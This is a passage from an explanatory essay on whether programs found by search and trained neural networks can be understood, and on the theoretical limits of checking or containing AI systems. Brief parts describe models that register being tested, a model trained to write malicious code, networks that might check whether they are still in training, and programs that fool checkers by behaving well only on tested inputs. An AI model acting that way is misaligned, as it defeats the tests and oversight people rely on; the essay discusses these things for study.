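In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could understand logic programs found by a learning system. Logic programs consist of rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y". Participants couldn't work out a new relationship of this kind from examples, but they could apply the definition the system had found. So people can understand some programs that they would have had trouble discovering.

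Another experiment in the same paper looked at what makes such programs hard to read. Both the complexity of a program and the names in it affected how well people understood it. Learning systems sometimes invent an intermediate relation, such as "parent" in the rule above, and label it with a meaningless symbol. The effect of these labels supports the earlier suggestion that ideas without names are an obstacle in themselves.

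Explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people a simple two-player game, with or without explanations drawn from a strategy that a machine had learned. The explanations helped when their rules were simple enough to learn and took less mental effort to apply than working out a move unaided. When the rules did not meet these conditions, people who saw them played significantly worse than people who had learned alone.

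In a more recent experiment, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used a language model to put learned logic programs into plain English. These explanations were rated better than ones from hand-written templates, but they did not significantly improve people's performance, so a good rating may not mean that an explanation helps. The researchers suspect that there was too much text for such easy problems.

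These programs were tiny and the tasks were short, so we can't infer from the experiments how people would cope with something like c14. The experiments do show that an explanation is worth testing on people who didn't help write it. Nobody seems to have done this for the particle account of density classification or the two-threshold account of bin packing.

### What the explained programs have in common

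In each successful case, people could see the program at work or had a short piece of code that did the important part. They would have learned very little from a final score alone. Crutchfield's team could look at a picture of every step, and Herrmann and Pallez could compare c14's choices with those of a familiar method, one item at a time.

They also found the right objects to describe the programs with. In density classification these were moving boundaries, and in bin packing they were gaps too small to fill. Neither appears in the original rule table or in c14's code. The coarse-grainings of rule 110 showed that simplifying a description isn't enough, because what remains also has to bear on the question. The moving boundaries did, since the size of a region affects how long its boundary takes to reach the next one.

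The problems may also have been fairly simple. Two elementary rules can take the vote perfectly, two thresholds capture most of what c12 and c14 do, and the hypercube comes from reversing binary digits. By contrast, nobody has found a simple reason for the 512-point cap set or for the shortest axiom of logic. The successes may therefore be due more to the simplicity of these problems than to a general ability to understand found programs.

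It is hard to judge how typical these cases are, because people are more likely to publish an analysis that worked. Herrmann and Pallez say they report only their successful experiments on c14. The density classification team is unusual in having sorted all 300 runs by strategy, though it analysed only a few rules in detail.

Later searches found rules that score higher, but the particle account may not explain them. One reached about 86% accuracy on rings of 149 cells, but its accuracy fell faster on longer rings than that of a well-known rule designed by people, apparently because its patterns were more complicated. *Gene Expression Programming* reports two more rules with about 82.5% accuracy, which it describes as better than any rule written by hand. Researchers can publish a rule because it scores higher, even if no one has explained how it works.

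A found program may also lack an explanation because nobody has looked for one. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, yet Herrmann and Pallez found none that had tried to work out why FunSearch's heuristics beat Best Fit. Two people then made considerable progress toward an explanation. To find out how often such efforts succeed, researchers would have to choose a sample of found programs before studying them, and report the failures as well.

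## Are trained neural networks found programs?

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the outputs are close to the right answers for a set of examples, so nobody chooses the weights by hand.

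A trained network is a found program by the definition used here. The program space is every possible setting of the weights, and the evaluator is the *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. This doesn't mean that every finding about tiny Turing machines holds for language models, but Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that many do, because training in effect searches the computational universe for programs that do what people want.

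### Learning with arrays of rules

Wolfram began with a conventional network of about 100 parameters, trained to reproduce a function that jumps between 0 and 1. He then limited each unit to at most two inputs, and such a network could still learn the function. Finally, he eliminated the continuous numbers.

This left a *rule array*, which is like a cellular automaton except that each cell at each step can follow a different rule from a short list. The choice of rules replaces the weights. Wolfram marks the input x by the position of a single black cell in the top row and reads the function's value from the position of the black cell in the bottom row. Training changes one random entry at a time, as in his evolution experiments, and keeps each change unless it increases the total error over all the examples.

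After 50,000 such changes, one array came close to reproducing the function. Other runs ended in different arrays, nearly all of which computed the function accurately. Wolfram could not tell from pictures of the arrays how they worked. He also tried every possible top row, including rows with several black cells. The most common result was an empty bottom row, and the next most common were the exact answers for 0 and 1. But a small change to the top row could switch the result, and he found no simple description of which changes would do so.

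In another experiment, each cell followed either rule 4 or rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Rule 4 keeps a black cell black if both its neighbours are white, so a single black cell lasts forever. Rule 146 turns the same cell white. An easy solution is therefore to use rule 146 for one cell in the middle column, at the step where the pattern should end, and rule 4 everywhere else. Random changes normally miss this solution and produce a complicated pattern that happens to last 50 steps.

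Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The stones are pieces of irreducible computation, and the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones happened to fit. He therefore doesn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained network does. He also thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would probably remove the abilities that make them useful. He allows for pockets of reducibility, but doubts that they will necessarily concern anything people want to know.

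Wolfram's experiments show that training can succeed without producing an obvious mechanism, but he judged mainly from pictures, so they don't rule out a hidden one. The 128 entries of the voting automaton looked just as meaningless until Crutchfield's team filtered out the regular patterns, and Wolfram doesn't report trying anything comparable on his arrays. An array can also look complicated without being irreducible, because a table of answers is always a shortcut for an array of fixed size with a few dozen inputs.

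### How far the comparison holds

The space of possible networks is enormous. A network with only 100 weights, each limited to 16 values, has 16^100, or about 10^120, possible settings, compared with 4,096 two-state Turing machines. But the space is narrow in another way, because an ordinary feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order, whatever its weights, and then stops. The halting problem that complicated Wolfram's census therefore doesn't arise for a single pass through such a network. It can return when a language model writes a long text, because the model repeatedly takes its own output as input.

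The search also differs because weights can change by tiny amounts, so one can calculate which way to move them. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 5. For an input of 3 it gives 30, but the right answer is 27. Raising w₁ by 0.01 would raise the output by 5 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.15, and raising w₂ by the same amount would raise it by 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06. Training therefore lowers both weights, and w₁ by more. These rates of change make up the *gradient*. Backpropagation calculates them for all the weights together by working backwards through the network and reusing intermediate results. By contrast, testing every change separately in a rule array with n rows and n columns takes about n⁴ operations, which is 100 million for n = 100.

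It isn't clear whether following gradients leads to more understandable programs. Wolfram tried a rough equivalent on his arrays, testing every possible change and making the best one. When the goal was a particular lifetime and the array started uniform, this produced a slow but orderly solution. So some of the disorder in the earlier arrays came from the random search rather than the task. But the same method soon got stuck on the function with jumps.

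A language model has billions of weights, whereas the smallest Turing machines have four lines in their tables. More parts usually make a program harder to explain, especially if they are tangled together. But a larger program can also be easier to understand. Wolfram built some rule arrays by hand from a logical formula, and people could follow them even though they were much larger than the arrays that search found for the same function.

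The training data may matter most. Wolfram's arrays learned arbitrary targets, and nothing in the task favoured concepts that people already have. Language models learn from text and code that people wrote, so distinctions such as singular and plural, or open and closed brackets, help reduce the loss. This gives researchers some idea what to look for inside a model, but they still have to check whether it represents these distinctions in a recognisable form.

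### Adding on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues had an early success with a much simpler task. In a 2023 paper, they explained how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had learned to add two numbers modulo 113. That means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The network treats the numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours. Moving the hand by 100 hours and then by 50 leaves it at 37. The network stores angles as sines and cosines, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

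cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the hand, which is 1 for the correct answer. With only one slow clock, the hour next to the correct answer would still score 0.998. The network therefore combines several clocks that run at different speeds, which agree fully only on the correct answer.

The team tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed without the waves that correspond to the clocks, but still worked with only those waves. Nobody designed the network to use trigonometry, and its loss rewarded only correct answers, so this is a clear case of a found program that people came to understand.

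It is also a favourable case, because mathematicians already had tools for describing addition that wraps around. Other researchers soon found that networks with a slightly different design can learn the same task by another method, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another that gives the same answers.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

In an ordinary network, nearly every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, and training can spread one concept over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this in transformers trained on Python code by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

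The team then wrote 20 small tests, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each test, they removed as many parts of the network as they could without losing accuracy, by replacing each part's activity with its average. The circuits that remained were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with similar overall performance. Removing only these circuits badly damaged performance on the tests, so the network depended on them.

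One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that should end a string in the code. Near the start of the network, one signal indicates an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

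Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in longer text, so the circuit can miss a nested list. In simplified form, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10.

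Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, even with the rest of the network in place, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. They used their explanation to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't yet tried, which is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible story about it.

But the circuits they explained were small. The team analysed only three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some units in the quotation circuit also respond to other things in the training data. Sparse networks are very inefficient to train and run, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The team has also tried to link a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, so that people can learn about the ordinary network by studying the sparse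 one, but those results are preliminary.

The experiments partly support Wolfram's view that understandability involves a trade-off. At a given size, making a network sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. But when the team made the network larger without increasing the number of nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. Increasing a network's size can therefore offset some of the ability lost to sparsity, at least in small models. Nobody has shown how far this continues, and the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

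A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether people can explain individual weights without first choosing a task. It reports that they can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, and far fewer in ordinary ones. It also counts the zeros as trivially explained, which inflates the total. If 999 of every thousand weights are zero, almost all the weights count as explained before anyone has examined a nonzero one.

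### Words inside a large model

Researchers can also look for particular features in an ordinary large model without explaining its whole calculation. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for every position in the text. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to these numbers would affect the words the model produces, now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to pick out words the model is generally ready to use, whether or not they fit the present sentence. It produces a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

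The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". As the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed these signals, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it had not before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

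When these signals are suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the signals to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison is only about function, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The lens leaves most of the model unexplained, because most of the model's internal features lie outside the part the lens reads. Its lists are largely meaningless in about the first third of the layers, and the basic version covers only concepts that match a single token. More importantly, a word such as "fake" gives a clue about what the model has registered, but doesn't show how the network arrived at it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the lens approximate and incomplete.

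So far, explanations have become less complete as the networks have become larger. Nanda's team recovered almost the whole algorithm of a network that does one kind of sum, and Gao's team recovered small circuits from a small code model. Researchers can read only some of the intermediate results in a model that people use. These are pockets of reducibility, and at least some of them concern things that matter, such as whether the model is treating a situation as a test. This counts against Wolfram's pessimism about finding useful pockets, but not against his doubt that a complete explanation exists.

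### Are networks easier to study than brains?

In late 2022, before OpenAI's sparse networks and the Jacobian lens existed, people working on AI safety debated on an online forum whether irreducibility makes studying a network's circuits unlikely to be worth the effort. One participant argued that an advanced AI system interacting with the world would resemble an ecosystem, whose future nobody can work out without letting it happen. The most efficient way to predict the system's behaviour would therefore be to run it in the same environment. The participant concluded that studying its circuits in detail would take far too long to be a reliable safety plan, and that people should put more effort into simple measures, such as limiting what the system can do.

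The participant gave the Human Brain Project as a warning. It was a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its cells upwards, and he blamed its failure on irreducibility. The scientists he quoted instead thought the simulation was premature, and objected that the project had sidelined researchers who study thought and behaviour. The project's failure is evidence that explaining a brain is hard, but not that irreducibility is the reason.

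Another participant replied that people don't need to predict everything. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, a chess program, works can predict that it will beat them, even though nobody can foresee each of its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find a calculation inside a network that checks whether the network is still in training, and see that the network's behaviour depends on the result. The critic agreed that such rough predictions were possible, but thought researchers would need a lot of luck to get them from a network's fine details.

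The reply also listed advantages that neural network researchers have over neuroscientists. They can easily read every weight and activation in a network, calculate gradients, and watch the network throughout its training. They can also train small networks on toy problems, or change the training to make the result easier to understand. The critic had already considered easy access to the internals and expected it to speed up progress only moderately, because the network would still be irreducible.

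The research described above used each of these advantages. Nanda's team watched the clocks form during training, before the network became good at sums it hadn't seen. Gao's team changed the training, and the Jacobian lens depends on gradients. None of this required a shortcut for the whole network, so irreducibility wasn't the obstacle the critic had expected. But his argument was about systems more capable than any of those explained in detail, and his worry about time still applies to them.

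A third participant objected that some harm might come from long chains of events between an AI system and the rest of the world, which aren't stored in the system's weights. Even a complete explanation of the network would therefore tell people only a limited amount about such harm. This objection is separate from the claim that networks are too complicated to explain.

### A claimed proof that some things are uninterpretable

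Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that a complete explanation of a language model is logically impossible, whatever tools people develop. He reasons that if people could explain a model completely, they could write its behaviour as a set of readable rules. Those rules would be an expert system, a type of program prominent in the 1980s that applies rules written by specialists, and expert systems are weaker than language models.

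The expert systems people managed to build were weaker, but that doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules must be. Engineers in the 1980s had to get their rules by interviewing specialists, whereas researchers today can extract them from a network that already works. For example, the clock method was extracted from Nanda's network and is a complete set of rules for what that network does.

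To support part of his argument, Cheng cites a more mathematical claim from Ma, Wu and Han's *Gödel Incompleteness Theorem for PAC Learnable Theory* (2024), that there are "always objects that make a strong enough machine learning algorithm uninterpretable". This would matter a great deal if it were about people's ability to understand networks, so the paper's definitions are important.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learning method meets this standard for a class of concepts if, given enough random examples, it will probably find a hypothesis that is nearly right, such as one with at most 5% error, with 99% probability. The method must work for every concept in the class, whatever distribution the examples are drawn from, and the number of examples it needs must not grow too quickly as the allowed error and chance of failure shrink.

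Ma and colleagues call each hypothesis an "interpreter" because it turns an object into information. By their definition, an object is uninterpretable if no single interpreter in the available set produces the required result. The definition doesn't mention people or the inside of a network.

The central step of the proof combines interpreters from two sets. A combination of one from each set behaves like a small multiplication table:

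| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **p** | pr | ps |
| **q** | qr | qs |

In any table made this way, the entries on each diagonal have the same product, because pr × qs = ps × qr. No choice of p, q, r and s can produce a table with 1 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, because its diagonal products are 1 and 0. The proof constructs its uninterpretable object in essentially the same way.

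However, the table is easy to describe as the sum of two tables that each have a single 1 and that one combination can produce. A two-by-two table of random numbers would almost certainly fail the diagonal test too, so by this standard nearly every such table is uninterpretable. The proof is about what a single combination can express, which has little to do with what people can understand.

Even if one accepts the definition, the proof is only about "some objects". It doesn't show that any of them resembles a task for which people train networks, or that they include the features people most need to understand. One could also allow sums of combinations, which would cover the table above. Ma and colleagues expect any enlarged set of interpreters to have exceptions too, but researchers don't have to use one set for every network, since they can invent new concepts whenever the old ones fail.

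Cheng also cites a more relevant theorem from algorithmic information theory, which implies that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about the model on some inputs. This limits short explanations meant to cover everything a model does, but a short explanation can still be right about one feature. For example, the account of the bracket circuit correctly predicted the failure on long lists.

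## What human overseers can and cannot check

Arguments that nobody can oversee advanced AI often rest on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem is a standard result with a short proof, unlike the claims about uninterpretable networks, but people sometimes think it rules out more than it does.

Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Adds 1 to every number" is a property of behaviour, unlike "has fewer than a hundred lines". The theorem shows that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no single program can take the text of any program and always determine correctly whether that program has the property.

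### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program would ever stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

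Now suppose a checker C could tell whether any program adds 1 to every number. To find out whether some program T stops on an input I, one could:

1. Write a new program N that first runs T on I, ignores the result, and then adds 1 to whatever number N received.
2. Give the text of N to C, without running N.
3. Read off the answer. If T stops on I, N adds 1 to every number, so C answers yes. If T never stops, N never gets as far as adding, so C answers no.

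C would therefore solve the halting problem, so C can't exist either. The same argument works for other properties. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we can replace the adding step with any program that has it. If a program that never answers has the property, we replace the adding step with a program that lacks it, and C's "no" then means that T stops.

### What the theorem leaves open

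The theorem rules out a single procedure that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. People can still prove that a particular program adds 1, as the induction proof showed for the two-state machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The program N is hard to judge only because T could be anything.

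People can also limit which programs they check. Wolfram could identify all 17 two-state machines that add 1 because he had only 4,096 to examine. Rice's theorem does not apply to a finite collection of programs, since some list of yes-or-no answers, one for each program, is correct. But there may be no one who can find that list and show that it is correct.

A time limit helps too. One can learn whether a program stops within a million steps on the input 7 by running it for that many steps. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". If it accepts only programs it can prove correct, it never accepts a bad one, but it will reject some good ones.

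### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the theorem to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. The paper models the machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and can act on the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever R would harm people on input D, and lets it act otherwise.

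Suppose a program runs an arbitrary program T on an input I, then runs a routine that harms people. It does harm exactly if T stops, so no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful, because that would solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to a superintelligence if it can simulate any Turing machine and its input can be anything such a machine might run.

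CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also do any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons and are not unpredictable in principle. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but some developers have already given up the safeguard it relies on, since many AI agents write and run code.

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A guard that runs only programs proven harmless fails this definition, even though it never lets a harmful program through. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods may achieve an arbitrarily small error rate, but they don't discuss methods whose only errors are blocking harmless programs.

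In their model, harm is also a separate routine that the program calls. A guard could let T run indefinitely and block that call if it ever comes, without having to predict whether it will. Harmful actions in the real world are not marked this way, and one may look innocent when a program takes it. Recognising harm is therefore a serious difficulty, but a separate one from the halting problem.

In an earlier version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) compared the difficulty of containment to that of recognising busy beavers. They noted that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. Volunteers have since settled them all, although no general method for recognising busy beavers can exist. The comparison therefore also shows that people can sometimes answer every case of a fixed size, even if some cases of a slightly larger size, such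 as Antihydra, remain unresolved.

Alfonseca and colleagues also make a more practical argument, that formal verification, the use of proofs to check programs, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. They argue that a machine meant to fight epidemics or poverty has to take the whole world as input. Proofs about such a machine's effects do seem out of reach, but it may be possible to prove things about some of its parts or about a device that limits it.

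### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no general checker exists and propose building AI systems that people can check. In their model, a system turns an input into an output, and a "judge" function returns true or false for each pair. The system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. They assume that someone has already written a judge that captures what people want.

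If a network always stops and takes L bits of input, overseers can check it on all 2^L possible inputs. But even a 28 × 28 black-and-white image has 784 bits, so there are about 10^236 possible images. This method has been called intractable, and one suggestion is to limit such checks to about 2^80 steps. Even that would take one computer 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

Their filter is more practical. The judge examines each output as the network produces it, and if the judge returns false, the filter sends a harmless default instead. A step counter cuts the network off if it takes too long. Nobody needs to understand the network, but someone has to write the judge. The filter also needs a default that is always harmless, such as a chatbot's refusal to answer, and an aircraft's control system has no such default in mid-air.

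The filter also examines outputs one at a time. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent calls a model repeatedly in a loop, and that a judge written for single outputs gives no assurance about the whole run. They would therefore make the whole agent stop after a limited number of steps.

The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), claims that a system's alignment becomes decidable once people can be sure the system stops. This needs a further condition. For any program T, we can write a second program that, given n, runs T for n steps and prints "bad" if T has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. The second program stops on every input, but it prints "good" every time only if T never stops, so a checker that could tell whether such programs always print "good" would again solve the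 halting problem.

The claim holds for their network because there are only finitely many inputs of a fixed length. It also holds for any system that must stop within a fixed number of steps, since the system can read only a limited amount of input in that time.

Real computers have finite memory, so their behaviour is always decidable in principle. Someone could run a computer with no further input until its memory returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 states, so the run can be too long for anyone to finish. People would then need a proof that makes the run unnecessary, as there is for machine 378.

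### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the problem also applies to finite, halting systems. He concedes that the safety of any one fixed finite system is decidable, though in the worst case the check probably takes impossibly long. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds for every finite system at once. The operator of one system doesn't need to know that, unless the system may turn into any of the others.

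Gumbau Mezquita considers an update rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule can make some safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status after the next update. He concludes that people can permanently certify a system as safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

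That conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input with a number no greater than 100. At each update, all the answers move one place to the right. The new answer for input 0 is 0, unless the old one was 7, in which case it is 101. This rule can make a safe program unsafe, since a program that always answers 7 will answer 101 for input 0 after one update. It also meets the technical conditions, so the theorem applies to it. Now start with this program:

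| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second version | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third version | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With each version, the 1 moves further to the right, and every other answer is 0. No two versions behave alike, but all of them are safe because none ever answers 7. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but someone can still prove that a particular system will stay safe. They can also restrict the updates, though Gumbau Mezquita notes that this gives up some of the system's ability to improve itself.

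He also proves that a program can fool any checker that sees its behaviour on only finitely many inputs, by behaving well on exactly those. This is a sound warning about tests, and the adding machine that first fails at 63 is a real example. But he claims that every checker that finishes has this limit, and he overlooks checkers that examine a proof instead of test results.

This matters for his argument that one AI can't usefully supervise another. He reasons that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises, and is then just as hard to certify. But a proof checker can be a small program, even if only a very capable system could find the proof. People still have to check that the proof is about the right property.

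His point about timing is more useful in practice. If a new version starts work before its check is finished, it acts unchecked for a while, however good the check is. Operators can prevent this by keeping the new version idle until the check is complete, though they may not like the delay.

### Wolfram on rules for AI

Wolfram has a different reason for doubting that people can keep AI within limits they understand. He thinks they would have to give up too much. He says our bodies are full of irreducible computation, so people who used only technology they understood could not even match what biology has achieved.

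Wolfram (2023) argues in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that no rules can guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad if the AI or its surroundings are computationally irreducible. People can be sure of particular features of the system, but the rest of its behavior can always surprise them. The only systematic way to prevent surprises is to make the system reducible, but then it can't use the full power of computation.

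*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) likewise claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and irreducible behaviour. Neither argument shows that the behaviour people care about will be unpredictable.

Wolfram expects people to write a kind of constitution for AIs, and in his 15-year review of his book he argues that it can't be as simple as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because there is no limit to the number of cases it would have to cover. This argument is much stronger for rules about what an AI should do than for limits on what it can do, since a short rule can cover unlimited cases. For example, "Never deliver more than 10 ml an hour" is a complete rule for limiting a drug pump, but a pump can obey it and leave a patient without the drug. A rule for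 when to give the drug has to take account of many medical facts, and a short one would probably be wrong for some patients.

Wolfram also expects that even a carefully written constitution would have consequences nobody foresaw. People patch human laws when new cases arise, but he warns that there would be no room for patches if AIs ran everything by themselves under a fixed constitution. This is a good reason for people to keep the power to change the rules, and irreducibility doesn't force them to give it up.

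Wolfram goes too far in claiming that nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. If a pump has a separate valve that shuts whenever the flow reaches 10 ml an hour, it is easy to prove that no AI controlling the pump can exceed that limit, provided the AI can't alter the valve. This proof covers only one kind of craziness, though, and people would need a separate argument for each of the others.

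### Searching only among checkable programs

Whoever runs a search chooses which programs to consider and which to keep, so they can require a proof that each program is safe, or build the candidates in a way that makes separate proofs unnecessary. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with operations that people have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety. For example, if a program's inputs lie between 0 and 100 and it uses only the maximum, minimum and average of two numbers, its output must also lie between 0 and 100, however many operations it contains.

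Suppose the search may also add, subtract and halve numbers, and a checker accepts a program only if it can show that the output stays between 0 and 100. The checker works out the range of each intermediate result. Here is how it would treat two ways of averaging a and b:

| Program | Ranges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | a + b is 0 to 200; half of that is 0 to 100 | Accept |
| a + (b − a)/2 | b − a is −100 to 100; half of that is −50 to 50; adding a gives −50 to 150 | Reject |

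The two programs always give the same answer, so the second is correct too. The checker rejects the second program because the checker doesn't account for the connection between a and b − a. The result could be 150 only if a and b − a were both 100, which would make b equal to 200.

Rejecting a correct program loses nothing here, because we can keep the other one. The same is true of Wolfram's cellular automata that double a number. Someone who insists on an argument can discard the rule that has merely worked up to 100,000 and use the one that must always settle. Rejection is a real loss when nobody can prove that the only useful program found so far is correct.

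A better checker would accept both averages, but no checker that accepts only programs that stop on every input can accept all such programs. For any such checker, we can list the programs it accepts and write a new program that, given n, runs the nth program on the list with n as its input and adds 1 to the result. The new program always stops, but its result differs from the first program's on input 1, from the second's on input 2, and so on, so no program on the list computes the same function.

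Wolfram is therefore right that insisting on proofs rules out some computations. But the proof doesn't show that any of them would be useful, because the computation it constructs is designed only to differ from those on the list.

A searcher can also ask for readable programs, but no computer can check readability the way it can check a proof. Short code and sensible variable names are easy to reward, but they don't guarantee an explanation, as FunSearch's c14 showed.

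### Checking new code against old

Requiring a superoptimiser to prove its results takes little extra effort, because the old code serves as the specification. STOKE, a superoptimiser that Stanford researchers introduced in 2013, runs candidate programs on test inputs and then uses an automatic solver to check the ones that pass. The solver treats the input bits as unknowns, writes each program's output as a logical formula, and searches for an input on which the old code and the candidate give different outputs. If no such input exists, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, the candidate is wrong, and if it runs out of time, users can keep the old code.

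Massalin's four-instruction program for the sign of a number shows why this is worth doing. Its third instruction, negx, subtracts both the number and the carry from zero. The more ordinary instruction neg ignores the old carry. If neg replaces negx, the program still passes every test from −1024 to 1024. In fact it is right for every 32-bit number except −2,147,483,648:

| Instruction | With negx | With neg |
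|---|---|---|
| add d0,d0 | d0 = 0, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 1 |
| subx d1,d1 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 |
| negx d0 or neg d0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 |
| addx d1,d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = −2 |

Doubling this number leaves 0 in the register, because the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. negx still has a carry to subtract, so the third instruction produces a carry, as it does for other negative numbers. neg has nothing to subtract, so it produces no carry and the final answer is −2 instead of −1. A random test has one chance in 4.3 billion of finding this input, but a solver that compares the two programs must find it before it can answer.

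Equivalence checks have limits too. If the old code has a bug, equivalent new code will have the same one. Code with loops is also much harder to check than a short sequence of instructions, and the first version of STOKE worked only on code without loops. Many programs found by search have no older version to compare them with, because people were looking for a program that does something new.

### A scheduling rule at Google

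Google had a choice between a readable program and a learned one when it wanted a better way to assign computing jobs to machines. A job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its unused processors are stranded, because no further job can use them. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve describes how the system searched for a function that scores each machine for a given job. Let p be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The score is

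−(p + m + p/m + m/p),

and a higher score is better.

Suppose a job would use half the free processors (p = 0.5) and half the free memory (m = 0.5) of one machine. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine it would use half the free processors but only an eighth of the free memory, which gives −(0.5 + 0.125 + 4 + 0.25) = −4.875. The first machine scores higher because the job would use the same fraction of both resources. The sum of the last two terms, p/m and m/p, is smallest when p and m are equal, and the first two terms are smaller on machines with more free capacity.

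According to the report, the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The team preferred it to a policy learned by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. The rule performed better and, according to the report, was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Because Google didn't have to give up performance for readability, the example doesn't show how much it would have been willing to give up.

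Google also limited the rule to ranking machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine without room for it. This protection would work just as well if nobody understood the rule. Reading the formula does help engineers anticipate when the rule might do badly, for instance if jobs began to compete for something other than processors and memory.

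### What oversight needs

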